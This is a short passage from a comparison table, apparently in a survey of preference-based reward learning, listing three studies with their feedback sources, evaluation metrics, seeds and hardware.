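| Reward repair (Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues) | Scripted, with random Bradley-Terry errors | True return | None separate | 9 | None |
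| *CoRe* (Ni and colleagues) | Vision-language model | Task success | None separate | 3 | UR5 arm |
| Navigation (Nayak and colleagues) | People | Reaching the goal; blind choices by three annotators | Clearance | Several, with standard deviations | None |
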